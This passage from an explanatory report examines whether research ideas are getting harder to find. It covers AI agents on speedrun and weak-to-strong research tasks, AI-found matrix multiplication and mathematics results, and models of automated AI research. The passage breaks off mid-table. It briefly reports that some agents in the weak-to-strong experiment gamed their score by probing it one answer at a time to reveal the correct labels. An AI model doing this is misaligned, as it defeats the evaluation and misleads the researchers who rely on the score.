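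Other results from 2026 show agents making small gains. In May, *NanoGPT-Bench* found that coding agents recovered only 9.3 percent of the progress that people had made and spent most of their computing power on tuning settings. In June, an automated system from the company Recursive cut the speedrun record by 2.8 percent, from 79.7 to 77.5 seconds, according to BestHub's *Recursive AI's First Results*.

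Agents did better on another track of the contest, which counts training steps instead of seconds and allows changes only to the optimizer and related settings. *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), by the AI company Prime Intellect, reports that agents based on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 carried out about 10,000 runs in two weeks. Their best result was 2,930 steps, compared with a human record of 2,990. However, the agents built on methods that people were publishing during the contest. When the company required them to use only new ideas, they could not improve on the baseline.

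In August, Prime Intellect tested 18 models without internet access. *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reports how much of the gap between the starting point of 3,290 steps and a new human record of 2,600 steps each model closed in its best run.

| Model | Steps | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,018 | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2,920 | 54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,726 | 82% |

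GPT-5.5 had reached 2,950 steps in May, when it could read other people's work, although it also had far more computing power and some human guidance. Most of the models in the August test produced similar ideas. The stronger models tested their ideas more carefully, repeating borderline experiments and returning to rejected ideas after other parts of the program had changed. None invented a fundamentally new method, and the ideas that worked resembled published ones.

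The ranking is uncertain, because Prime Intellect could do only a few runs per model and let the promising ones continue longer. Still, the range from 8 to 82 percent is much larger than the typical difference between two runs of the same model after a day, which was about 54 steps, or 8 percent of the gap.

### Research with and without a score

Agents have beaten human researchers by a wide margin on at least one problem outside the speedrun. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues studied how to train a strong model when the only labels come from a weaker one. The problem resembles people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. A method scores 0 if the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 if it does as well as it would with correct labels.

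Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days and reached 0.97, using 800 hours in total at a cost of about $18,000. The agents had an advantage, since two people can't work nearly that many hours in a week. But the agents cost only about $22 an hour, and anyone who can pay for more computing power can run more of them.

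The agents could also check their score as often as they liked, and some exploited this by changing one answer at a time and seeing whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label. Wen and colleagues therefore tried two of the agents' methods on new tasks. The best method worked in both mathematics and coding, and the other worked only in mathematics. They also tried another of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system and found no clear improvement.

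Wen and colleagues also found that agents left to choose their own research directions soon converged on a few, such as having a model train on its own answers. Agents that were each given a different starting direction progressed faster and reached higher scores. Without assigned directions, extra agents would partly duplicate each other's work, which lowers λ.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, a July 2026 study, gave agents a harder kind of problem. They had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing power to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers. According to the study, the agents completed all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on either question. The papers' original authors graded the results and rejected both. The agents misjudged what would be worth publishing, responded unimaginatively to flaws in their experiments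 and had trouble abandoning approaches that weren't working. A second model in a different set-up failed in the same ways. Two papers are a small sample, and authors who have spent months on a question may be hard to impress with a different approach.

In the weak-to-strong experiment, agents could quickly find out whether an idea worked, but in the two unpublished papers they first had to work out what would count as an answer. Much of the work of making AI software more efficient is like the weak-to-strong experiment, because developers can measure speed and cost. But some changes to training show their benefit only in large models, where a single test can cost millions of dollars.

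### The apple-picking model

To explain how agents can improve on the best human work without being able to replace people, Cunningham and Shetty compare ideas to apples on a tree. A robot picks quickly but reaches only the lower branches, while a person picks slowly and can reach the whole tree.

Let h be the share of ideas within the agents' reach, x the money spent on people and y the money spent on agents. People find the remaining ideas at a rate of u per dollar, and agents find those within their reach at a rate of v. Then

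share of ideas left = h × e^(−ux − vy) + (1 − h) × e^(−ux)

The first term covers the low ideas, which both people and agents can find. The second covers the high ones, which only people can find, so y does not appear in it. (Cunningham and Shetty write λ for h, but it has nothing to do with duplication.)

In this hypothetical example, agents can find 60 percent of ideas and search ten times as fast per dollar. Spending is in millions of dollars, u is 0.1, and v is 1.

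| Spending | Ideas found by people alone | Ideas found by agents alone |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 10% | 38% |
| $2 million | 18% | 52% |
| $5 million | 39% | 60% |
| $10 million | 63% | 60% |
| $20 million | 86% | 60% |

The agents at first find ideas almost four times as fast as people, but they have nearly stopped finding new ones by $5 million, and people overtake them at about $9.2 million. The cheapest plan is to spend the first $2.6 million on agents, which finds 56 percent of the ideas, and all further money on people. At $2.6 million, an additional dollar spent on agents finds as many ideas as one spent on people.

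Suppose a stronger model arrives at that point, equally fast but able to reach 80 percent of the ideas. Another $1 million spent on agents raises the share found from 56 to 71 percent, and $3 million raises it to 79 percent. Then progress stalls again. Running the old model for longer would not have helped, because it would have kept searching the ideas already within its reach. Cunningham and Shetty loosely estimate that, as of March 2026, agents could add the equivalent of between a week and a month of professional work to a well-optimized program before stalling.

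METR's agents gained quickly and then leveled off, as the model predicts. The agents in Prime Intellect's August test kept improving for longer. Fable 5 made half of its progress on the first day and the rest over the following week or so, while Opus 4.8 gained 110 steps on the first day and 162 over the next two. These agents started from a less optimized program, which presumably had more easy ideas left. The large differences between AI models fit the prediction that each new generation can reach ideas that the previous one could not.

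Jones's equation describes technology with a single number, A, so it makes no difference which ideas people have already found. In the apple-picking model, the low ideas left matter separately from the high ones left. To connect the two, Cunningham and Shetty set A equal to [ln(1 ÷ share of ideas left)]^(1/β). If only people do research, the share left is e^(−ux), so A is (ux)^(1/β) and keeps growing with total spending, as in Jones's equation. If only agents do research in the example above, the share left never falls below 40 percent, so the logarithm never exceeds 0.92, however much anyone spends. We therefore can't use a value of r estimated from human research to determine whether agents with limited reach could keep progress going alone.

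### When agents could keep improving themselves

If the ideas concern AI itself, finding them can extend the agents' reach. Cunningham and Shetty assume that people first have to find some minimum number of ideas before useful agents exist. After that, each additional idea raises the reach of the next generation by a fixed amount, k. Let f be the number of ideas per unit of height just above the agents' current reach. Raising the reach by one small step then exposes f ideas, and those ideas raise the next generation's reach by k × f steps. Without further human research, improvement sustains itself only if

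k × f > 1

If k × f is 1.5, a first step of 1 leads to steps of 1.5, 2.25 and so on. If it is 0.5, the later steps are 0.5, 0.25 and so on, and the total, including the first step, never exceeds 2. The number of ideas can also vary with height, so agents could improve themselves quickly for a while and then stall where ideas are sparse. Cunningham and Shetty call this version a proof of concept and do not estimate k or f.

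The model leaves out several things that would help agents. People and agents never work together in it, and human discoveries never create new ideas that agents could find, though in practice they often do. For example, after people invented Muon, the agents on the optimizer track spent much of their time varying and tuning it. The model also gives agents an advantage they lack in reality, because their progress in it depends only on search, while real agents also need scarce computing power to test what they find.

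The model doesn't predict how soon a stronger generation of agents will arrive or how much more it will be able to do. Cunningham and Shetty quote the mathematician Terence Tao, who said that AI had solved the easiest of a long list of open problems and that the next big advance in models might solve a few more. Later in 2026, AI systems proved some of the most famous conjectures in mathematics.

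## Matrix multiplication after fifty years of human work

Since 1969, mathematicians have looked for faster ways to multiply matrices, which are tables of numbers. By 2025 their improvements had become tiny. In October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated method that improved on the record by far more than people had in the previous 36 years. In November OpenAI published a proof that no method can do better.

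### Seven multiplications instead of eight

The workshop from the section on solvers needs 6 planks and 1 hour for a bench, and 4 planks and 2 hours for a chair. Suppose one customer orders 2 benches and 3 chairs, and another orders 1 bench and 5 chairs. Multiplying the table of orders by the table of requirements gives the planks and hours each order needs.

| | Planks | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| First customer | 2×6 + 3×4 = 24 | 2×1 + 3×2 = 8 |
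| Second customer | 1×6 + 5×4 = 26 | 1×1 + 5×2 = 11 |

The standard method for multiplying two n × n matrices takes n³ multiplications, because the product has n² entries and each entry takes n multiplications. For two 2 × 2 matrices, that is eight multiplications.

In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to do the small case with seven multiplications. To get the first customer's 8 hours, for example, his method adds 2 × (1 − 2) = −2 and (2 + 3) × 2 = 10. This entry still takes two multiplications, but the method reuses the −2 and the 10 in other entries, which saves one multiplication overall.

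The saving grows with the size of the matrix. You can cut a large matrix into quarters and treat it as a two-by-two table whose entries are smaller matrices, then cut those into quarters, and so on. Each doubling of n then multiplies the number of multiplications by seven instead of eight. For matrices with 1,024 rows, which is ten doublings, the standard method needs about 1.07 billion multiplications and Strassen's about 282 million. Strassen's method needs about n^2.807 multiplications, because 2^2.807 = 7.

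The exponent of matrix multiplication, ω (omega), is the lowest power of n that any method can reach or come arbitrarily close to. It can't be below 2, because the answer has n² entries, and many researchers expected it to be exactly 2.

Neural networks multiply matrices in nearly every layer, and *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues, 2026) also mentions computer graphics as a use. Solving large systems of equations has the same exponent as matrix multiplication, so a better method for one gives a better method for the other.

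### From 2.81 to 2.371

The table follows the list of records in Zadeh (2026), in *A faster matrix multiplication algorithm through structured optimization*.

| Year | Record set by | Exponent | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | Strassen | 2.8074 | 0.19 |
| 1978 | Pan | 2.796 | 0.011 |
| 1979 | Bini and colleagues | 2.7799 | 0.016 |
| 1981 | Schönhage | 2.522 | 0.26 |
| 1982 | Romani | 2.517 | 0.005 |
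| 1982 | Coppersmith and Winograd | 2.4955 | 0.021 |
| 1986 | Strassen | 2.479 | 0.017 |
| 1990 | Coppersmith and Winograd | 2.3755 | 0.10 |
| 2010 | Stothers | 2.3737 | 0.002 |
| 2012 | Vassilevska Williams | 2.3729 | 0.0008 |
| 2014 | Le Gall | 2.3728639 | 0.00004 |
| 2021 | Alman and Vassilevska Williams | 2.3728596 | 0.000004 |
| 2023 | Duan, Wu and Zhou | 2.371866 | 0.0010 |
| 2024 | Vassilevska Williams and colleagues | 2.371552 | 0.0003 |
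| 2025 | Alman and colleagues | 2.371339 | 0.0002 |
| August 2026 | Dupont and colleagues | 2.371177 | 0.0002 |

Between 1969 and 1990 the exponent fell by 0.43. In the next 35 years it fell by 0.004, about a hundredth as much.

All the records of the past 40 years use what Strassen called the laser method. It starts from a different calculation that needs few steps for its size and contains many small matrix multiplications, which share some of their numbers. Mathematicians take many copies of this calculation and set carefully chosen numbers to zero, leaving separate matrix multiplications. The more that are left, the lower the exponent. According to *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent* (2026), Coppersmith and Winograd reached 2.388 with a better starting calculation, and then 2.376 by analyzing pairs of copies together. Later researchers analyzed larger groups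 or found ways to lose fewer of the small multiplications.

Each step took more work than the one before. When Dupont and colleagues went one level deeper than the 2025 record, the number of quantities to optimize rose from about 25,000 to 7 million. They used machine learning methods, then had AlphaEvolve, Google's program-rewriting system, improve their optimizer. The exponent fell by 0.00016, and AlphaEvolve accounted for about 40 percent of that.

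This looks like a clear case of fishing out, and mathematicians had proved that the method had limits. Andris Ambainis, Yuval Filmus and François Le Gall showed that analyzing ever larger groups of copies could not bring the exponent below 2.3725, and that a broad class of variants could not bring it below 2.3078. Duan, Wu and Zhou narrowly got past the first limit. In 2018 Alman and Vassilevska Williams proved limits on every approach then known, which the blog post *Limits on Matrix Multiplication* (2018) discusses. When the same two researchers set the 2021 record, Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021) described it as the end of progress with the method.

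### October and November 2026

In late September 2026, OpenAI reported an exponent below 2.258 in its collection of AI-generated mathematics. On October 2 it added a method with an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25, according to Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026). The method came from studying how polynomials multiply, using a theory Strassen developed in the 1980s to compare the difficulty of such calculations. Four days later, Zadeh published an improvement to the laser method that lowered the exponent by 0.00002.

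Outside researchers soon re-proved the result. Rafael Pass found an independent proof, and Alimzhan Amanov, Maxim van den Berg and Jeroen Zuiddam extended the method to every number system in which division works. Before the end of October, the complexity theorist Amir Shpilka had written an explanation with an explicit algorithm (*Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*, 2026). Amanov and colleagues also showed that this kind of argument can't prove an exponent below 9/4, though a different kind might.

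On November 24, OpenAI answered that question with a 111-page proof that ω is exactly 9/4. It had the exponent result checked in Lean, a program that verifies proofs step by step. Earlier lower bounds had shown only that a method needs at least a fixed multiple of n² multiplications, such as 2.5 × n², and a fixed multiple doesn't change the exponent.

The proof starts by supposing that some algorithm beats 9/4. Such an algorithm could repeatedly shrink networks of simple operations that check whether all the words in a list are different. A separate theorem, released the same day, sets a minimum size for these networks. Enough rounds of shrinking would take them below that minimum, so the algorithm can't exist.

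### How much had been left to find

The October method lowered the exponent by 0.12, about 28 times the total reduction from 1990 until then. At the average pace of the previous three years, the same reduction would have taken more than 500 years. The earlier small gains showed how much improvement was left in the laser method, but they were weak evidence of how far other methods could lower the exponent. No variant of the laser method covered by the 2.3078 limit could have reached an exponent of 2.25.

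The older records contain a milder version of the same surprise. After Strassen's first result, two improvements in the late 1970s each lowered the exponent by less than 0.02. Then Arnold Schönhage found that multiplying several pairs of matrices together could take fewer operations than multiplying them one by one, and the exponent fell by 0.26. Fitting Jones's equation to the record up to 1979, or up to 2025, would have given a β that was far too high for what came next.

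The researchers who expected ω to be 2 made the opposite mistake. They thought the exponent could fall 0.37 below the human record, but it could fall only a third that far. Neither the slow progress nor the experts' conjecture had given a good estimate of the ideas that remained.

Since November nobody has needed to estimate how many ideas for lowering the exponent remain, because the proof shows that there are none. It is rare to know this. In Jones's equation, technology can always improve further if people do enough research, and the theorem about compilers shows that every compiler can be improved. Nobody knows the minimum computation needed to train or run a language model of a given ability, so if progress in reducing it slows, developers could be near the limit or near the end of one approach.

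Only one question about matrix multiplication has been settled. OpenAI's paper also proves that multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes at least n^(9/4) ÷ 2 multiplications or divisions. For matrices with 10,000 rows, that is 500 million, while the standard method uses a trillion. A method could therefore use up to 2,000 times fewer of these operations than the standard one without contradicting the theorem.

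### What a better exponent is worth

The next table gives the number of multiplications for n = 10,000 if each method needed exactly n raised to its exponent.

| Method | Exponent | Multiplications |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3 | 1 trillion |
| Strassen, 1969 | 2.807 | 170 billion |
| Coppersmith and Winograd, 1990 | 2.3755 | 3.18 billion |
| Record in August 2026 | 2.3712 | 3.05 billion |
| October 2026 | 2.25 | 1 billion |

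By this measure, the 36 years of work after 1990 saved 4 percent, and the October method made multiplication about three times as fast.

Each method actually needs some constant times that number, and the exponent doesn't depend on the constant. The constants for the laser method are so large that nobody uses it. If the October method's constant were a thousand times as large as that of the method it replaced, the October method would be faster only for matrices with more than 10^24 rows. Strassen's 1969 method has a small constant, and some software uses it for large matrices, though it accumulates larger rounding errors than the standard method.

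A count of multiplications also leaves out the time a chip spends moving numbers in and out of memory. AlphaEvolve made a routine for training Gemini 23 percent faster by cutting a large matrix multiplication into pieces that suited the chip better, which doesn't change the exponent. So 9/4 is not the kind of advance in algorithmic efficiency that developers of solvers or language models measure. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson knew of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's October results, but expected people who understood the new ideas to find some.

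### Thirty-two famous problems in six months

Matrix multiplication was one of many old problems that AI solved in 2026. On October 6, OpenAI released 372 results. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 major open problems. Of the 372 results, 63 percent were full solutions and another 27 percent were proofs of special cases. The paper very roughly estimates the computing cost at $100 to $1,000 per result. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, including them raises the cost to about $1,000 to $11,000 per result.

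A company's own list of successes can't show how much of mathematics is affected, so *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and checked which had been resolved. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 were resolved in the six months before December 2026, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 combined. The most in any one of those years was four, and the recent pace was at least 70 times their average. The most famous of the 32 was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved in November with internal Claude models. Mentions measure how much attention a problem gets, which is useful here because many capable people had presumably tried these problems and failed. Some much-discussed problems may still be easier than obscure ones.

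djbinder found no support for one possible explanation, that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples. A single exception disproves a claim about every case, and a computer can check a great many candidates. But among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues got a similar share, 21 percent, for OpenAI's October release.

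### A faster pace or a single harvest

A new kind of searcher can make a field look productive for a while by finding what earlier searchers missed. In the apple-picking model, agents quickly take every idea within their reach and then stall. The mathematician Thomas Bloom, who runs a website of Paul Erdős's problems, expected something similar from modern techniques. He hoped that clearing up the obscure problems would leave "a core of interesting, difficult problems" (Quanta Magazine, 2026).

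Some of the AI results do seem to come from ideas that were already available but that people hadn't used. Roman Sauer, one of the mathematicians in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), recognized one of his favorite techniques in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart." The 9/4 method applied a theory from the 1980s, and people re-proved it within weeks of learning the answer, so it was probably within human ability all along. An AI system that knows the techniques of every field can try combinations that few people would think of. There are many such combinations, but the supply is limited, like the backlog of theory that made solvers improve so quickly in the late 1990s.

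The order of events fits a single harvest less well, because the most impressive results should then have come early and tailed off. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an AI had disproved a conjecture by Erdős. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented solutions to ten problems on which the main result had not advanced for at least a decade. The 372 results followed in October, and the results on the Riemann hypothesis and the lower bound for matrix multiplication came in November. Newer models seem to have solved problems that older ones could not, although the companies also chose what to attempt and when to publish.

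New results can also supply ideas for other results. According to OpenAI, the May disproof had already led to further work by August. *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) reports that two outside mathematicians spotted a result in the matrix multiplication paper that the model had not been asked for. While proving its main theorem, the model had also settled a 1970s question about how large a circuit must be to check a list for repeated items.

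The pace in djbinder's count cannot last, because at 32 problems every six months, the remaining 68 would be solved in about 13 months. If the pace drops before then, the easier problems were probably solved first. If it holds, any lasting acceleration will have to show up in questions that mathematicians have not yet asked.

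## What the cases share and where they differ

The table lists the main cases. Growth rates are in log points per year, so 0.01 is about 1 percent a year. For most software, researchers know only average growth rates, so the bracketed figures assume steady progress. Under that assumption, research productivity falls exactly as fast as effort grows. A dash means there is no usable figure.

| Case | Period | Output growth | Effort growth | Change in research productivity | r |
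|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American economy | 1930–2015 | 0.015 | 0.04 | −0.05 | 0.3 |
| Chip density | 1971–2014 | 0.35 | 0.07 | −0.07 | 5 |
| Corn yields, seed research | 1969–2009 | 0.014 | 0.08 | −0.10 | 0.14 |
| Cotton yields, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | 0.014 | 0.01 | +0.01 | – |
| New drugs | 1970–2015 | – | 0.05 | −0.035 | – |
| Listed firms' sales | three decades | 0.10 | 0.07 | −0.11 | 0.9 |
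| Linear solvers | 1998–2018 | 0.11 | 0.07 | (−0.07) | 1.1 |
| Mixed-integer solvers | 2001–2020 | 0.20 | – | – | – |
| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | 0.15–0.35 | 0.08 | (−0.08) | 1.8–3.5 |
| Compilers | 2003–2025 | 0–0.035 | – | – | – |
| Stockfish | 2013–2024 | 0.55 | 0.23 | (−0.23) | 0.8 |
| Image classifiers, training | 2012–2022 | 0.92 | 0.64 | (−0.64) | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, practice needed | 2015–2019 | 0.76 | 0.46 | (−0.46) | 1.6 |
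| Language models, training | 2012–2023 | 0.99 | 0.52 | (−0.52) | 1.9 |
| AI software, Tadepalli's average | 2012–2025 | 0.92 | 0.86 | (−0.86) | 1.1 |
| NanoGPT speedrun | 2024–2026 | 1.8 | – | fell about 12-fold in all | 0.5 |
| Matrix multiplication | 1969–2026 | exponent fell from 3 to 2.25 | – | – | – |

### Research productivity falls almost everywhere

Research productivity fell in every case where effort is known to have grown by more than about 1 percent a year. The exception is cotton, where the broad count of research barely grew and the data are weak. In every sample of listed companies that Bloom and colleagues checked, fewer than 5 percent had roughly constant research productivity, meaning that it changed by less than 1 percent a year.

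This agreement is less informative than it looks, because research productivity can stay constant only if progress speeds up as fast as effort grows. Tadepalli estimates that research staff at leading AI companies grows by 0.86 log points a year. If AI software becomes 2.5 times as efficient in one year, constant research productivity would require a 9-fold gain the next year and a 170-fold gain the year after. The widespread fall in research productivity is strong evidence against Romer's assumption, but it doesn't show in which fields ideas are getting harder to find fastest.

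In most cases, the fall also depends on measuring progress in percentages. In an example from an essay published by the OECD, constant research effort raises crop yields by the same amount each year, so their growth rate drops from 1.5 to 1 percent. In Jones's equation, this corresponds to a β of exactly 1.

### Why the returns differ so much

The returns to research, r, range from about 0.14 for corn seeds to about 5 for chips, with the American economy at about 0.3 and AI software near 1. Differences between the technologies probably explain part of the spread. Chip makers could keep shrinking the same component for decades, while an acre of corn receives a limited amount of sunlight. Bloom and colleagues suggest that the speed of airplanes, and perhaps education, may have a high β. The figure for the economy combines all such activities, including many that research has hardly changed.

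The rest of the variation between cases comes from measurement. Estimates for language models alone run from 0.1 to 2.7, depending on how one measures efficiency and effort, so the differences between chess, image classifiers and language models in the table mean little. The gap between corn and chips is about 35-fold, too large for any of the measurement problems to explain.

### Surveys of many algorithms

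Researchers tend to study software that has improved a lot, so the software rows may make programming look more fertile than it is. In 2010, the US president's council of science advisers wrote that in many areas better algorithms had contributed far more than faster processors. Its evidence came only from linear solvers, according to Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*

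An earlier paper, *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013), took a broader view, covering SAT solvers, game-playing programs, the factoring of large numbers, physics simulations, optimization and machine learning. In most of these domains, better software contributed 50 to 100 percent as much to progress as better hardware did. Chess programs, for example, gained around 50 Elo points a year for four decades, roughly half of it from hardware. Grace couldn't separate the effects of software and hardware for factoring, where the largest number anyone had factored grew by about 5.5 digits a year over two decades while computing power rose ten-thousand-fold.

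Grace warned that many of these cases were also chosen with hindsight, which can greatly affect how fast progress appears. In SAT competitions between 2007 and 2011, solvers got 5 to 15 percent faster a year, but surveys that picked their test problems afterward showed much faster progress. Grace found little data on research effort, so the study can't provide estimates of r.

Sherry and Thompson reduced the selection problem by starting from 57 textbooks. They also went through more than 1,137 research papers, and grouped the algorithms into 113 families, each of which solves one problem, such as sorting a list. They counted a new algorithm as an improvement only if its worst-case number of steps grew more slowly with the size of the problem. For instance, going from n² steps to n × log n cuts the number of steps by a factor of about 100 for a list of a thousand items and about 50,000 for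 a list of a million.

| Problem size (n) | Median improvement per year | Families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 43% |

Just under half of the algorithm families barely improved, even for large problems. Another 14 percent improved by more than 1,000 percent a year on average, because a method whose number of steps grows much more slowly with problem size replaced one whose number of steps grows exponentially. The median family improved as fast as hardware only at a problem size of about a trillion.

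Some of the families that barely improved had probably received little attention, and others already had the best possible algorithm, so the lack of improvement does not necessarily mean that people tried and failed. The survey also leaves out much of the progress that matters in practice. Modern SAT solvers are far faster than those of the 1990s on the problems engineers give them, but they can still take exponentially long in the worst case, so the survey's measure would not include that gain. Sherry and Thompson also left out approximate methods, which many programmers use when exact ones are too slow.

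A better growth rate can come with a large constant that cancels the benefit, as in matrix multiplication. Sherry and Thompson reconstructed the full number of steps for 65 percent of the families and found that including the constants hardly changed the results.

They also found that progress slowed. In the 1970s, researchers improved 34 percent of the algorithm families then known, and the share fell in later decades. Fishing out is one possible reason. Researchers may also have reached the mathematical limit in some families, or turned to approximate methods.

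### Progress in jumps

Sherry and Thompson found that algorithms improve in large, infrequent steps, while hardware improved smoothly. The average family of algorithms had only 1.44 improvements after the first one. Grace found mostly smooth progress from year to year. The two results are compatible because Grace followed whole programs, which combine many techniques, while Sherry and Thompson counted only changes that are abrupt by definition.

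Whole programs also improve suddenly when developers adopt a new approach, as with Stockfish's neural network and the n-gram hints in the speedrun. The same can happen when developers start using a backlog of published ideas, as the makers of mixed-integer solvers did in 1998. Jumps from a backlog are easier to anticipate because the unused ideas are already in the literature, but the backlog eventually runs out. An estimate of r from a period that includes either kind of jump will probably be too high as a guide to later years, and an estimate from a period without one may be too low.

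The 2012 breakthrough in image recognition came partly from a backlog of existing ideas. Grace quotes an email from the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who said the field was stunned when one team got 15 percent of images wrong and everyone else got 25 percent wrong. LeCun explained that the team used a well-established kind of neural network. He attributed the improvement to a very efficient version for graphics processors, which could train the network in about a week, and to eight months of trying out tricks.

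### Software and hardware at a similar pace

LeCun's explanation suggests that some ideas have to wait for faster computers. That might also explain why software and hardware have often improved at similar rates, as they did for SAT solvers and, more roughly, for linear and mixed-integer solvers. Epoch AI suggests that better hardware lets researchers explore more complex algorithms, some of which turn out to be more efficient.

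Faster computers can also make an existing algorithm more beneficial by letting people use it on larger problems. A method that cuts computation by a factor of 100 on a small problem may cut it by a factor of 50,000 on a large one. The benefit of switching to Transformers similarly grew with the scale of language models. In such cases, software appears to keep improving alongside hardware even if nobody has a new idea.

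But faster computers don't guarantee better software. Compilers improved by at most a few percent a year while chips improved much faster, and nearly half of the algorithm families barely improved at all. Cutting planes went unused for decades mainly because few people turned the theory into reliable code. Selection may also partly explain the similar rates, since comparing software with hardware is most interesting where software has improved about as fast.

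If software ideas depend on hardware, the estimates of r for software are too high for a world where the stock of chips stops growing. Computers improved throughout the periods in the table, and most of the estimates attribute all software progress to researchers.

### Fields that seemed exhausted

In 2013, machine learning looked like one of the less promising fields in Grace's survey. Grace described its progress in percentage accuracy as "steeply diminishing," although progress on some vision tasks had recently sped up. One specialist said that programs for extracting information from text still reached only about 60 percent accuracy after at least 20 years of intensive study. By 2017, the research group AI Impacts had updated its summary of the study to note that machine learning had since progressed faster.

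The main reason for the mistake was that a different approach was about to take over, as also happened in linear programming in 1984 and matrix multiplication in 2026. The choice of measure contributed too. Accuracy can't exceed 100 percent, so gains in percentage points must eventually shrink, even if each improvement is more useful than the last. Grace pointed this out for machine translation, where going from 90 to 91 percent may be worth much more than going from 30 to 31.

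A research brief from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (2017) likens predictions that ideas will run out to predictions of "peak oil." Geologists kept forecasting that oil production would peak, and then companies found deep-sea and shale oil, which cost more to extract. Innovations likewise keep coming, but they take more and more research effort. The comparison fits the economy as a whole better than it fits software, where a new approach has sometimes made further progress easier.

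Revivals are also easier to remember than fields that stalled for good. In 1971, for example, researchers cut the time needed to build an optimal binary search tree, a structure for looking up data, from exponential to n × log n. Fifty years later, Sherry and Thompson found no exact method whose running time grows more slowly. A slowdown is therefore some evidence that few ideas remain, but a mathematical proof would be much stronger evidence.

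### What smooth trends can't reveal

An identification problem arises when different explanations fit the same data equally well. Suppose research effort grows by exactly 5 percent a year and technology by 1.5 percent. Jones's equation fits this perfectly with a duplication parameter λ of 1 and a difficulty parameter β of 3.3. It fits just as well with λ at 0.5 and β at 1.67, because their ratio, r = λ/β, is 0.3 in both cases.

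The difference would appear only if effort changed abruptly. If the number of researchers suddenly doubled, growth would at first double with λ at 1, but rise by only 41 percent with λ at 0.5. The extra growth would fade more slowly with λ at 0.5, so technology would end up about 23 percent above its old path in both cases.

Real data are less smooth than this, but often not by much. Between 1948 and 2014, American productivity and research effort had a correlation of 0.974. Erdil and colleagues calculate that this correlation makes 67 years of data about as useful for separating λ from β as three independent observations. Their best estimates were 1.33 for λ (standard error 0.82) and 5.4 for β (standard error 2.5). They estimated r at 0.25, with a standard error of only 0.06 once they excluded fits in which more research slowed progress.

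Other studies don't settle the matter. Erdil and colleagues cite two meta-analyses by Neves and Sequeira, which found that ideas get harder to find only slowly as knowledge accumulates, but that researchers duplicate a good deal of one another's work. Bloom and colleagues assume no duplication in their benchmark and attribute the whole decline in research productivity to β.

Even r is meaningful only if research drives progress. Suppose better schooling had raised productivity by 1.5 percent a year and the additional researchers had contributed nothing. Dividing 1.5 by 5 would still give 0.3, and measured research productivity would still fall by 5 percent a year.

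Erdil and colleagues tested this possibility by comparing their model of the American economy with one in which research effort has no effect. Their model fitted better, but if effort had no effect, chance would produce an advantage that large about 13 percent of the time. They conclude that any belief that more researchers raised American productivity has to rest on reasons outside these data. Such reasons exist, since somebody had to invent the technologies, but they don't show how much difference additional researchers made. The evidence for Stockfish was stronger, because the number of tests rose and fell more independently of progress.

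More years of smooth growth would add little information. By Erdil and colleagues' rule of thumb, five observations with a correlation of 0.5 would be more informative than those 67 with a correlation of 0.974. Researchers need cases in which effort changed suddenly for reasons unrelated to how promising the field looked.

Estimating λ and β for AI software would also require the number of researchers to change separately from computing power. Suppose some AI companies lost a fifth of their researchers because of new visa rules but kept all their chips. If the companies measured their software's efficiency every month, the immediate slowdown in its growth relative to unaffected companies would help estimate λ, and how quickly the gap in growth rates closed would help estimate β.

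## Whether automated software research would speed up or slow down

Suppose AI systems take over all research on AI software while their developer's stock of chips stays fixed. Better software then lets the same chips run more automated researchers, which look for further improvements. If this loop kept getting faster, it would be a software intelligence explosion. In the simplest models, progress speeds up if r, the returns to research, is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1.

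Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, illustrate the loop with one automated researcher that writes one paper a month. The first two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can then run two researchers. In one version, each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last. The second doubling takes 6 papers, which two researchers write in three months, and the third takes 18, which four researchers write in four and a half months. In the other version, each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last, so the first three doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months and just over 1 month. Improvements get harder to find in both versions, but in the second the number of researchers grows faster than the number of papers needed for each doubling. Mathematically, efficiency in the second version would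 become infinite after eight months, though in practice some limit would stop it first.

### What r decides

With the duplication parameter λ at 1, Jones's equation gives

time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(1/r − 1)

When r is 1.3, each doubling takes about 0.85 times as long as the one before, and when r is 0.7, each takes about 1.35 times as long. The table shows when efficiency would reach various levels if the first doubling took 30 days.

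| Efficiency compared with the start | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | day 30 | day 30 | day 30 |
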